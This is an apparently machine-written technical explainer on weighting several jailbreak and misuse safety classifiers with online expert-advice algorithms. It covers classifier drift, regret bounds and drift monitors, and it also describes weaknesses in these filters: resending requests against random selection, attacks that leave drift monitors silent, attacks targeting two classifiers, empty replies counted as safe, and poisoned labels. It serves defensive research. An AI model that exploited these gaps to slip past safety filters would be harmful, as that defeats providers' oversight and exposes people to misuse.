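# Combining jailbreak and misuse classifiers by online reweighting with expert advice

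## What is being combined, and how does the combiner learn?

Companies that offer AI models to the public also run safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that score requests or answers for jailbreaks or misuse and can trigger a block. Anthropic and OpenAI each run several. The classifiers make different mistakes, and each one's reliability changes as attackers change their methods, so the weight given to each verdict needs to change over time.

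Prediction with expert advice is a theory, dating from the late 1980s, of how to make a series of decisions using many fallible advisers without knowing in advance which to trust. The usual method gives each adviser a weight and reduces that weight whenever the adviser errs. In safety filtering, the advisers are classifiers, and the algorithm that weighs them is called a combiner. It turns their outputs into one decision to allow or block a request, and updates the weights as verdicts on past requests come in.

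### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Misuse is using a model to do harm, such as by asking it for working malware. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines a jailbreak as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for adversarial prompts that get around the model's own trained refusals. Many harmful requests are made in plain words without a jailbreak, and some jailbreaks produce nothing dangerous.

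A classifier's output is a score, here a number from 0 to 1, higher for content that is more likely to be harmful. The provider picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. That leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Filter allows it | Filter blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Miss (false negative) | Correct block |
| Benign request | Correct pass | False alarm (false positive) |

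Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more benign ones. One way to choose it is to decide how many refusals users will tolerate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of some Anthropic classifiers so that they refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic instead chose to block many requests that it knew were probably benign, as a safety margin. A blocked request to Fable 5 goes to a less capable model, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains.

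### Where the classifiers sit, and why there are several

A classifier can read the request before the model answers, or the answer while the model writes it. An older Anthropic system used one classifier for each. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the request together with the answer so far, because an answer can look harmless without its question. Other classifiers take as input the large model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word, instead of text. When an activation classifier fires in the GPT-5.6 system, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

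Developers also check for misuse after a conversation ends. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection as a layer alongside refusals and classifiers, and Anthropic mentions offline monitoring in a follow-up post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI can also send accounts that cross a risk threshold to manual review. These later checks are a natural source of labels for a combiner, meaning verdicts on whether a request was actually harmful.

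One reason to run several classifiers is to save compute. In a two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a small model screens every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to a model roughly three times its size. A flag at the first stage only escalates the exchange, so the system can tolerate many false alarms at that stage. OpenAI similarly uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, which a slower "safety reasoner" then compares with a written taxonomy of threats. According to OpenAI's 2025 technical report on the related model gpt-oss-safeguard, the slower check sometimes runs asynchronously, so the user does not have to wait for it.

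Different harms also call for different classifiers. Anthropic, for example, handles some kinds of fraud and scraping outside its cybersecurity classifiers. For a combiner, the most important reason to use several classifiers is that they can fail on different requests. If they all failed on the same ones, reweighting them would not help. Cunningham and colleagues combine activation classifiers with classifiers that read text because the activation classifiers appear to pick up signals that the others miss. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to decorrelate the two layers.

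### One round, in order

In the theory, an expert is anything whose advice the combiner weighs. It can be a classifier, the same classifier at another threshold, or a fixed rule such as "block if any two classifiers fire". The pool contains K experts, and the combiner runs for T rounds. For example, there might be K = 4 classifiers and T = 10,000 labelled requests. Each round runs as follows.

1. A request arrives.
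2. Every expert gives its advice: block, allow, or a score in between.
3. The combiner decides. It can take a weighted vote and block when the experts in favour hold more than half of the total weight. Or it can draw one expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follow that one.
4. A label arrives, from a person or from a judging model.
5. Each expert incurs a loss between 0 and 1. In the simplest scheme a wrong verdict costs 1 and a right one costs 0.
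6. The combiner multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss). The learning rate η (eta) is a positive number that sets how strongly one round's loss changes the weights.

In symbols, with wᵢ(t) for the weight of expert i in round t and ℓᵢ(t) for its loss:

wᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ(t) · exp(−η ℓᵢ(t))

This rule is called exponential weights, or Hedge. Only the proportions between the weights matter, so we can divide each weight by the total and work with shares pᵢ(t) that add up to 1.

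The fifth step applies to every expert, including those that the combiner overruled, so the provider needs all four verdicts on each labelled request. A two-stage system does not supply them, since the second model never sees most of the traffic. The provider can fill the gap by running the missing classifiers later on the labelled requests alone. (An answer-reading classifier has nothing to read when the filter stopped the request at the door, unless the provider generates the answer offline.)

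The loss needs to be chosen more carefully than in the simplest scheme, which assigns a loss of 1 to every error. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 requests are harmful. A classifier that never flags a request makes 10 errors, while one that catches all ten harmful requests but raises false alarms on 0.5% of the benign ones makes about 50. The combiner will therefore learn to give more weight to the useless first classifier. If a false alarm instead has a loss of 0.1 and a miss has a loss of 1, the total losses are 10 and about 5, and the combiner will favor the second classifier.

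### A single update by hand

Suppose classifiers A, B, C and D each start with a weight of 0.25, and η = 0.5. A votes to block a request and the other three vote to allow it, so the combiner allows it by a weighted vote of 0.75 to 0.25. The combiner then receives the label, which shows that it missed a harmful request.

A was right and keeps its weight. The other three each have a loss of 1, so the combiner multiplies their weights by exp(−0.5), which is about 0.607.

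| Classifier | Advice | Loss | Weight before | Weight after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Block | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.355 |
| B | Allow | 1 | 0.250 | 0.152 | 0.215 |
| C | Allow | 1 | 0.250 | 0.152 | 0.215 |
| D | Allow | 1 | 0.250 | 0.152 | 0.215 |

The new weights add up to 0.705, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Graded losses work the same way. If B had scored the harmful request 0.4 and the loss were the distance from the correct answer of 1, B's loss would be 0.6 and its weight would be multiplied by exp(−0.3), about 0.741.

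After one mistake, the combiner would still allow the request if the classifiers split the same way again, by 0.645 to 0.355. A outweighs the other three together only after three such rounds, or eleven with η = 0.1. A higher learning rate lets the combiner adapt to changes sooner but also makes a single wrong label more harmful.

### Regret

The theory judges a combiner by its regret. Take the version that draws one expert at random. Its expected loss in a round is the average of the experts' losses, weighted by their shares, which comes to 0.75 in the round just worked. Regret after T rounds is the sum of these losses minus the total loss of the single expert that turned out best:

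R(T) = Σₜ Σᵢ pᵢ(t) ℓᵢ(t) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢ(t)

The first term is the algorithm's total loss, summed over all rounds and experts, and the second is the total loss of the expert that did best in hindsight. *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice* (Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, 1994) likewise compares the algorithm's total loss with that of the expert that had the least loss on the particular sequence. Exponential weights is attractive because this difference has a proven upper bound that grows much more slowly than T.

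Regret compares the combiner's loss with that of the best classifier in the pool, so it can be low even when the error rate is high. If each error has a loss of 1, and over 10,000 requests the best of the four classifiers makes 400 errors and the combiner makes 460, the regret is 60 and the combiner's error rate is 4.6%. If a new kind of attack defeats the whole pool, and over the same number of requests the best classifier makes 4,000 errors and the combiner makes 4,030, the regret is only 30 but the combiner's error rate is 40.3%.

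With a fixed learning rate and losses counted as above, the combiner's total loss can also never be lower than its best expert's. To benefit from classifiers that catch what others miss, a provider has to add the joint rule ("block if A or C fires") to the pool as a separate expert. A weighted vote can sometimes outperform every expert in the pool, but the formula above does not measure that.

### Reweighting and retraining

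Unlike any of this, retraining changes the classifiers themselves, and it is a much bigger job. When Anthropic wanted fewer false alarms from Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026, it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate safeguarded from allowed content. It asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, built new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research. The whole process took several weeks. Earlier that summer, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to close a reported bypass, accepting more false alarms on routine coding in exchange.

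Reweighting updates four weights after each label, which takes very little computation. If labels arrive quickly enough, it can shift weight within hours from a classifier that has gone stale to one that still works. It cannot make any of the classifiers recognise something new, so a provider would want to retrain them as well. The combiner should treat a retrained classifier as a new expert, because its predecessor's weight may reflect errors that the new version no longer makes or accuracy that it has not yet shown.

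### Origins

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992, revised from 1989 work) starts from a pool of prediction algorithms, one of which will probably do well, though nobody knows which. A master algorithm takes a weighted vote and multiplies the weight of each mistaken member by a fixed factor β below 1. With β = 0 this becomes the older Halving Algorithm, which discards a member at its first error. That would soon empty a pool of safety classifiers, because they all make mistakes eventually. The results hold for the worst possible sequence because they require no probabilistic assumptions about the cases or the labels.

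Vladimir Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) generalized both the weighted majority rule and Bayesian updating, in a setting where the decision and the state of nature together determine a loss. Vovk's *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* (1997) places these methods in a wide family of "exponential weight" algorithms. Freund and Schapire introduced Hedge in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (1997), using the example of a gambler who divides a fixed stake among friends who bet on horses. Hedge multiplies each friend's weight by β raised to the power of that friend's loss, which is the rule above with β = exp(−η). The losses can be any numbers between 0 and 1 and need not come from predictions or correct answers. This suits safety filtering, where the loss may measure how serious an error is instead of counting mistakes.

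### What the protocol takes for granted

A live filter may not meet this scheme's assumptions. The protocol assumes that a correct label arrives every round, but a provider can label only a fraction of its traffic, and those labels can be wrong. Regret compares the combiner with the single expert that did best over the whole period, which is a poor standard if the best classifier in March is the worst in May. The scheme also combines misses and false alarms into a single loss, with their relative severity fixed in advance. A provider may instead want a hard limit on false alarms, or find that misses become more harmful after a new model launches.

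An attacker who adapts to what gets through is the hardest case. Freund and Schapire's regret bound holds even if an adversary chooses the losses after seeing the combiner's current weights, but it compares the combiner with each expert only on the requests that actually arrived. If the combiner had followed classifier A from the start, the attacker would have sent different requests, so the bound doesn't show how well A would have done on its own. The attacker can also influence the weights if some of their requests are labelled.

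## How quickly do safety classifiers lose reliability?

Reweighting is only useful if classifiers lose reliability at different times, and how fast the combiner has to react depends on how they lose it. Drift can be gradual, with requests changing a little each week and a classifier's error rate rising slowly. The break can also be abrupt, when a new kind of attack or a change to the provider's own system suddenly makes a classifier much worse. An old attack can also return after months out of use, which may make a classifier with a poor recent record the best one again.

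### Gradual drift in the jailbreaks of 2023

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures gradual drift using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests from February to December 2023. All the jailbreaks are universal, meaning the same text works with many different harmful questions. Most came without a question, so the researchers attached a different one to each to prevent a classifier from scoring well by memorising questions.

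About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Archived copies of the site supplied 76 usable texts and a record of their votes. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks for each day, half imitating novices, who choose in proportion to a jailbreak's total votes, and half imitating experienced users, who choose whatever is gaining votes fastest. This simple model determines most of the day-to-day mix of jailbreaks, though the texts themselves are real. Another 900 come from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from Discord, Reddit and similar sites, which the researchers relabeled because its labels were poor. The benign requests come from WildChat, where the researchers also found 54 more jailbreaks among the ordinary conversations.

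Piet and colleagues trained a classifier on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They also tried self-training, in which the classifier labels each week's requests and then retrains on its own labels. With the threshold set for 0.1% false alarms, the self-trained classifier caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, against 95.8% (give or take two points) for one that was never retrained. Retraining on correct labels for every request did no better than self-training. In this data, the drift was slow enough that each week's classifier could label the next week's jailbreaks almost perfectly.

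Self-training depended on having enough human labels at the start. With one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained classifier could not get down to 0.1% false alarms. At 0.3% it caught 97.3%, compared with 99.8% for retraining on correct labels. Retraining monthly instead of weekly lowered the figure to 95.6%, about the same as never retraining. At 1% false alarms, weekly self-training was slightly worse than never retraining, at 97.5% against 98.0%. Each of these results comes from a single run. A provider that self-trains a classifier would benefit from keeping the old version in the pool, in case training on its own labeling errors has made the new one worse.

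Self-training helped little against attacks unlike any in the data. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained classifier on two families of machine-generated attacks, and it caught 12% of the GCG attacks and 9% of the AutoDAN attacks. A method they call active monitoring caught 59% and 40%. It separates a suspected jailbreak from its question, substitutes ten other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. Because this tests what the jailbreak does rather than how it looks, its performance held steady over the ten months. But on the ordinary jailbreaks it caught 81.5% at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the self-trained classifier caught 99.8%. A combiner could use both, since the better of the two depends on the attack.

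Apart from that last test, the study covers only human-written, single-message jailbreaks. It also assumes that attackers either don't know about the classifier or don't try to get around it. The rise to 5.5% therefore reflects changes in which jailbreaks are popular, and attackers who probe a live classifier could make it lose reliability much faster.

### New threats in a live product

More recent evidence comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company that sells a safety classifier to businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 new threats required updates to the classifier in about two months of spring 2026, or about one every four days. Some were new styles of jailbreak, and others were plainly worded requests in categories the classifier had never learned to flag.

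An automated pipeline wrote training data for each threat and retrained the classifier. It closed 14 of the 15 threats. The six that Ming and colleagues describe in detail took 16 to 24 hours each. Before the pipeline, Sangfor's staff could handle three or four new threats a month.

Ming and colleagues also tested other companies' open classifiers on those six threats, without updating them. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and are lowered by both misses and false alarms.

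| New threat, in order of appearance | Sangfor, before updates | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | YuFeng-XGuard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak style 1 | 72.7 | **93.4** | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 21.2 | **27.1** | 10.6 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0 | 55.4 | 33.8 | **88.8** |
| Gambling facilitation | 52.4 | 63.2 | 50.7 | **84.2** |
| Jailbreak style 2 | 84.1 | 86.3 | 80.5 | **86.5** |
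| Jailbreak style 3 | 58.0 | 77.6 | 65.9 | **78.4** |

Which of these four classifiers is best changes twice across six threats, and the last two leads are under one point. Sangfor's column understates its classifier's performance because the company picked threats that the classifier had let through. Every classifier did badly on territorial misinformation, probably in part because their developers define harm differently. No weighting of the four would have helped there, but retraining raised Sangfor's score to 99.0.

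### Breaks from the provider's own changes

A classifier can also fail even if the requests don't change. A classifier that reads a large model's activations depends on that model, and the provider may update the model without updating the classifier or its threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) tested this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using 16 public updates to open models. They trained a simple activation classifier on the older version, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and ran it on the newer version.

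In 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The fall came with an update to Mistral-7B-Instruct, when the classifier's catch rate also dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. Eight of these eleven shifts came from turning a base model into a chat model, a bigger change than a provider is likely to make while a classifier is in use, but the Mistral update was an ordinary new release.

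The classifiers remained almost as good at ranking harmful prompts above benign ones. AUROC, the standard measure of ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers became less reliable because all their scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the false alarm rate back to target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase, without new labels. If the pool contains the same classifier at several thresholds, an update that shifts scores this way can change which threshold is the best expert in a single day.

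In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated damage by disturbing the embeddings that safety classifiers read, which are lists of numbers representing a text. Classifiers lost less than 5% of their AUROC up to a disturbance of 0.01, but were close to guessing above 0.02. None of Shire and Kim's real updates harmed the ranking nearly this much, so the sharp drop is better read as a possibility than as a typical result.

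A classifier's settings can also make it fail. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used three reasoning models from 2025 to score prompts for safety. With a limit of 500 tokens per reply, the models gave valid scores for at least 99 of 100 prompts and separated harmful from benign almost perfectly. With a limit of 16, they used every token on hidden reasoning and returned no scores. Software that treats an empty reply as "safe" would let every prompt through. A combiner should record an empty reply as missing advice, not as a vote to allow.

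### Detecting drift without labels

Labels often arrive late, so a provider would like an alarm that works from the classifiers' scores alone. Leong's main experiment tests one based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. The monitor stores a reference sample of scores from ordinary traffic and compares it with the most recent 100 or 200 scores. At each possible score x, it computes the share of each sample at or below x, written F(x), and takes the largest difference:

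D = maxₓ |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 65% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.30. The alarm goes off when D exceeds a limit, which Leong set using streams of requests with no shift.

Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. Leong combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for 800 runs. A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift stayed quiet. That happened in 694 runs, or 86.8%. The other 106 all involved false alarms, since every shifted stream set off the alarm eventually. The average delay was 39.7 requests with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one, but it varied a lot:

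| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Mixed-language prompts | Public jailbreaks | Machine-optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 42.4 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.6 | 27.7 |

(The fifth kind of shift used long prompts, but the software cut off the harmful part in about two thirds of them.)

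This test is easy because the traffic switches at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which should change even a working classifier's scores. The 86.8% therefore measures how well the monitor detects a change in traffic, and doesn't show that it can detect a loss of accuracy. In a separate simulation, the KS monitor detected new prompts reliably only when they made up at least 20% of traffic. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected them at 4% but needed about 930 requests. When Leong mixed code, creative writing and long conversations into the benign traffic, the KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and it fell again only after recalibration on similar traffic.

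Leong tested the monitor on DeBERTa's scores with 22 prompts from attacks that had made DeBERTa score harmful content as safe. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. This is to be expected, because a successful attack produces the same low score as a harmless request.

A monitor that uses the classifier's internal state may do better. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small probes on the internal state of Llama Guard 3 to estimate the chance that each verdict is wrong. They introduced ten unfamiliar categories of harm, one at a time, raising each one's share of traffic from zero to 30% over 19,000 requests. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, about 7,300 requests into the rise. Updating only the probes, with a limited number of new labels, kept performance close to its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases. The remaining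 cases called for retraining the classifier. The test simulated changing traffic but did not include an attacker trying to fool the probes.

### Adapting after an alarm, and comparing classifiers

Leong also tested a way to adapt after the alarm without new labels. Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single label with a set of possible labels, chosen so that the set contains the correct label at a target rate, here 90%. The system abstains if the set contains both "harmful" and "benign", or neither. The 90% rate is no longer guaranteed when new requests stop resembling the labelled examples used for calibration, so the weighted version gives more weight to the calibration examples most similar to the new traffic.

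Reweighting did almost nothing for three of the four classifiers. The method could distinguish old requests from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration example the same minimum weight. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's prediction sets contained the correct label 17.5% of the time before reweighting and 19% after. DeBERTa's figure rose from 39.5% to 78.5%. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers fixed much of the problem on public jailbreaks, where Llama Guard's figure rose from 55.5% to 88.5%.

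Comparing classifiers worked better. Leong collected 49 attack prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe and looked for unusually large disagreements with a second classifier. Comparing DeBERTa with Llama Guard detected 37 of the attacks, and comparing it with Text-Moderation detected 46, even though Text-Moderation has the same architecture as DeBERTa. Using both comparisons detected 48. The Llama Guard comparison flagged random text of the same length only 12% of the time, so it was not simply flagging gibberish.

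An attack built to fool one classifier usually failed to fool another, which is encouraging for using a pool of classifiers. The result is less reassuring if an attacker has the weights of two classifiers and targets both at once. In one test, such an attack got six of 13 prompts past two classifiers that had both initially scored all 13 as harmful. The two classifiers were versions of the same model, which may have made the attack easier.

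### How often the best classifier changes

The larger the gap between classifiers' error rates, the fewer labels a combiner needs before it reacts. With η = 0.1 and a loss of 1 for every error, ten extra errors divide a classifier's weight relative to another's by about 2.7. If one classifier has drifted to a 5.5% miss rate while another stays at 0.2%, ten extra misses take about 190 labelled jailbreaks. If a model update raises one classifier's false alarm rate from 1% to 15%, ten extra errors take about 70 labelled benign requests. With a loss of only 0.1 per false alarm, the same change in weight takes about 700. On the GCG attacks, where active monitoring caught 59% and the self-trained classifier 12%, about 20 labelled attacks are enough for ten extra misses.

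Under gradual drift, the best classifier rarely changes. In the 2023 data, the retrained classifier overtakes the fixed one and is still ahead in the final month, so a combiner needs to switch only once and has months to do it. Abrupt breaks can come much more often. If the running case's 10,000 labelled requests covered Sangfor's two months, a new threat would appear about every 670 requests. The best classifier overall would change less often, because some threats are too rare to affect the totals and every classifier in the pool fails on others.

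None of these studies measured how often old attacks return. A classifier can learn new attacks without forgetting old ones. Sangfor retrains on data from every past threat, and its score on the first new jailbreak style was 96.7 right after the update for that style and 96.2 five updates later. The combiner's weights are a bigger problem, because a specialist classifier can lose most of its weight while the attack it detects well is out of use. If it makes 40 more errors than a rival during that time, then with η = 0.1 its weight falls to about 2% of the rival's. When the attack returns, the rival has to make 40 more errors than the specialist before their weights are equal again, unless the provider uses a variant of exponential weights that stops any weight from falling so low.

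## What does exponential weighting guarantee?

Exponential weights makes more errors than the best classifier while it learns which one to trust. Its main guarantee limits this difference, called the regret. With K experts, T rounds and a suitable learning rate, the regret is at most √(T ln K / 2) for any sequence of requests and labels. For example, with four classifiers and 10,000 labelled requests, the combiner makes at most about 83 more errors than the best classifier.

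### The proof

The proof tracks W(t), the total weight of all the experts, without rescaling it after each round. Each of the K experts starts with weight 1/K, so W(1) = 1. The total shrinks quickly if the combiner does badly, but it can never be smaller than the best expert's own weight, so there is a limit to how badly the combiner can do.

The lower limit comes first. After T rounds, an expert with total loss Lᵢ has weight exp(−ηLᵢ)/K. Write L for the total loss of the best expert. Since the total weight includes that expert's weight,

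ln W(T+1) ≥ −ηL − ln K

For the upper limit, take a single round. It multiplies the total weight by the average of the experts' factors, weighted by their shares:

W(t+1) / W(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ(t) exp(−η ℓᵢ(t))

Write h(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ(t) ℓᵢ(t) for the combiner's own loss in that round. Hoeffding's lemma connects the two quantities. In the form that *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) uses, any random quantity X between a and b satisfies

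ln E[exp(sX)] ≤ s E[X] + s²(b−a)²/8

Here X is the loss of an expert drawn at random according to the shares, so a = 0 and b = 1. Setting s = −η gives

ln W(t+1) − ln W(t) ≤ −η h(t) + η²/8

The round worked by hand earlier satisfies the lemma. In that round, η was 0.5, the combiner's loss was 0.75, and the total weight fell from 1 to 0.705, which has a logarithm of −0.350. This is just below the lemma's upper limit of −0.375 + 0.031 = −0.344.

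Adding up all T rounds, with H for the combiner's total loss, gives ln W(T+1) ≤ −ηH + η²T/8. This has to be at least as large as the lower limit, so −ηL − ln K ≤ −ηH + η²T/8. Rearranging and dividing by η gives

H − L ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the regret from learning slowly, which shrinks as η rises, and the second is the regret from overreacting to single rounds, which grows with η. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln K / T), which gives the bound √(T ln K / 2). In the running example, η is 0.033, each term is about 42, and the sum is 83.

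Over 10,000 requests, 83 errors add 0.83 percentage points to the error rate, and four times as many labelled requests would halve that increase. With only 100 labelled requests, the bound is about 8 errors, or 8 percentage points, which is too loose to be very useful.

Some accounts give a bound of √(2T ln K), which is twice as large. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives it by a simpler analysis and leaves the tighter bound as an exercise. The algorithm is the same apart from the learning rate.

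### When the number of rounds is unknown

The best η depends on T, and a provider rarely knows how many labelled requests a filter will process before someone changes it. One remedy is the doubling trick. The combiner sets η for a short run, and each time it reaches the end, it restarts with equal weights and sets η for a run twice as long. This multiplies the bound by at most about 3.4, but each restart discards everything the combiner has learned.

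The combiner can instead lower the learning rate gradually. Chernov (2010) proves in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* that ηₜ = √(4 ln K / t) keeps the regret below √(T ln K) for every T. In the running case, this bound is 118 errors instead of 83. The combiner has to recompute each weight from the expert's total loss so far, as exp(−ηₜ × total loss), because the old weights reflect a higher learning rate.

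With a very large pool, the extra regret from not knowing T in advance nearly disappears. Cai and colleagues published an algorithm in September 2026 that does not require T in advance. According to *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026), its regret is at most √(T ln K / 2) times a factor that approaches 1 as K grows. The factor approaches 1 slowly, so the result helps little with four classifiers.

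### Could another algorithm do better?

The regret bound for exponential weights is almost tight. In *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) construct, for any even K, a sequence on which the algorithm's regret approaches √(T ln K / 2) as T grows.

Their sequence has two stages. In the first, two halves of the experts take turns being right. After each round the combiner shifts a little weight toward the half that was just right, and that half is wrong in the next round. This adds about η/8 to the regret per round, which produces the second term of the bound. In the second stage, the last T^(3/4) rounds, one expert is always right and the rest are wrong. The combiner loses about (ln K)/η before it has moved nearly all the weight to that expert, which produces the first term. In the running case, the 9,000 alternating rounds add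 about 37 errors to the regret and the final 1,000 add about 42, for a total of 79 against a bound of 83. Real classifiers are unlikely to fail in such a regular pattern, so a combiner's regret in use would probably be much lower.

When the pool is small, a different algorithm could beat exponential weights, but only slightly. In *Finite-Time 4-Expert Prediction Problem*, Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2019) derived the lowest worst-case regret any algorithm can achieve with four experts. For large T it is ½√(π/2) × √T, or about 63 errors in the running case. The algorithm that achieves this would make at most about 20 fewer errors in 10,000 than exponential weights, and it has to evaluate an integral to set the shares.

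Calder and Drenska (2026) proved in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* that the best achievable regret with five experts is about 0.692√T. For T = 10,000, that is 69 errors, compared with a bound of 90 for exponential weights. Nobody knows the exact value for six or more experts. As the number of experts K grows, the best achievable regret approaches √(T ln K / 2), so with a large pool, a better worst-case algorithm would gain almost nothing over exponential weights.

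### When the best classifier makes few errors

The bound of 83 is the same whether the best classifier makes 100 errors or 4,000. If it makes only 100, the combiner could make nearly twice as many and still be within the bound. Freund and Schapire prove a second bound that improves as the best expert's loss falls:

H − L ≤ √(2L ln K) + ln K

At an error rate of 1%, L is 100 and the bound is about 18.

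The improvement comes from a different inequality in the second half of the proof. Hoeffding's lemma adds η²/8 in every round, even when all the experts are right. Freund and Schapire instead use the fact that exp(−ηx) is at most 1 − (1 − e^(−η))x for any x between 0 and 1. A round in which nobody errs then adds nothing, and the result is

H ≤ (ηL + ln K) / (1 − e^(−η))

The formula no longer contains the number of rounds. Tuning η for L gives the square-root bound. For L = 100, the tuned rate is ln(1 + √(2 ln K / L)), or 0.154. The next table compares the two bounds at several learning rates, for four classifiers and 10,000 requests.

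| Learning rate | Regret bound for any L | Regret bound if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 151 | 140 |
| 0.033 | **83** | 44 |
| 0.1 | 139 | 20 |
| 0.154 | 202 | **18** |
| 0.5 | 628 | 31 |

A provider whose best classifier is usually right can therefore use a higher learning rate than the worst-case formula recommends. It has to estimate L in advance, but a rough estimate is enough. If it tunes the rate for 400 errors and the best classifier makes 100, the bound is 35 instead of 18. The small-loss bound is better than the worst-case bound only while the best classifier's error rate is below about 24%. Freund and Schapire note that no algorithm can improve the square-root term by more than a constant factor.

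Neither bound gives much protection when harmful requests are rare. In the earlier example, with 10 harmful requests in 10,000 and a loss of 0.1 for each false alarm, the useful classifier has a total loss of about 5. The small-loss bound then allows the combiner a total loss of about 10.1, so a combiner that missed all ten harmful requests and raised no false alarms would still be within the bound, with a loss of 10. The guarantee usefully limits misses only if the labelled requests include many more than ten harmful ones.

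### Random selection, averaging and voting

The combiner's loss in the proof, h(t), is the expected loss of the version that draws one expert at random, so the bound applies to that version's expected number of errors. If the expected number is 118 and the requests do not depend on earlier draws, the actual number has a standard deviation of at most 11. With random draws, however, the same request can be blocked once and allowed the next time, so an attacker may gain by sending it again.

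The bound also covers a weighted average of the experts' scores if the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average score is never more than the average of the losses. Chernov's proof starts from this property. Squared error is an example of a convex loss. Suppose four equally weighted classifiers give a harmful request scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Their squared errors average 0.48, while their average score of 0.375 has a squared error of 0.39.

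This is enough if the provider uses the score itself, for instance to decide which conversations a person reviews first. But blocking requires a threshold, and the loss of a yes-or-no decision is not convex. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter allows the request in this example, so its loss jumps to 1.

A weighted vote has the same problem. It gives the same answer every time, but it can make about twice as many errors as the best classifier. When the vote is wrong, at least half the weight is on classifiers that are wrong, so h(t) is at least 0.5. The number of wrong votes is at most 2H. If the best classifier makes 100 errors and H is at most 118, the vote makes at most 236 errors.

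A better proof would not remove the factor of two. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 requests are harmful and hard to recognise, and that all four classifiers are right about the rest. A and B miss the first hard request, C and D miss the second, and the pairs keep alternating, so each classifier makes 100 errors.

On the first hard request, the weight is split evenly between blocking and allowing. The filter blocks only when more than half the weight favours blocking, so it allows the request. The update then lowers the weights of A and B, which voted to allow. On the second hard request, C and D hold more than half the weight and vote to allow, so the filter allows that request too. Their weights then fall, which restores the tie, and the pattern repeats. The weighted vote misses all 200 hard requests, while random selection with η = 0.033 misses about 101 on average.

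An opponent who can predict the decisions of a deterministic combiner can force it to make at least twice as many mistakes as the best expert. If the pool has two experts, one that always blocks and one that always allows, the opponent can make the combiner wrong in every round. One of the two experts is right in each round, so the better expert is wrong in at most half of the rounds.

Voting often does better than its guarantee. If three equally weighted classifiers each err independently on 10% of requests, a majority vote errs on 2.8%, while following one classifier chosen at random errs on 10%. A provider has to choose between voting, which works well when the classifiers' errors are unrelated, and random selection, which has the stronger guarantee when the errors are related.

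### Adding rules that join classifiers

All these bounds compare the combiner with one fixed member of the pool. Bounding regret against a changing sequence of experts requires a different algorithm. An attack that every classifier misses adds nothing to the regret and leaves the shares unchanged.

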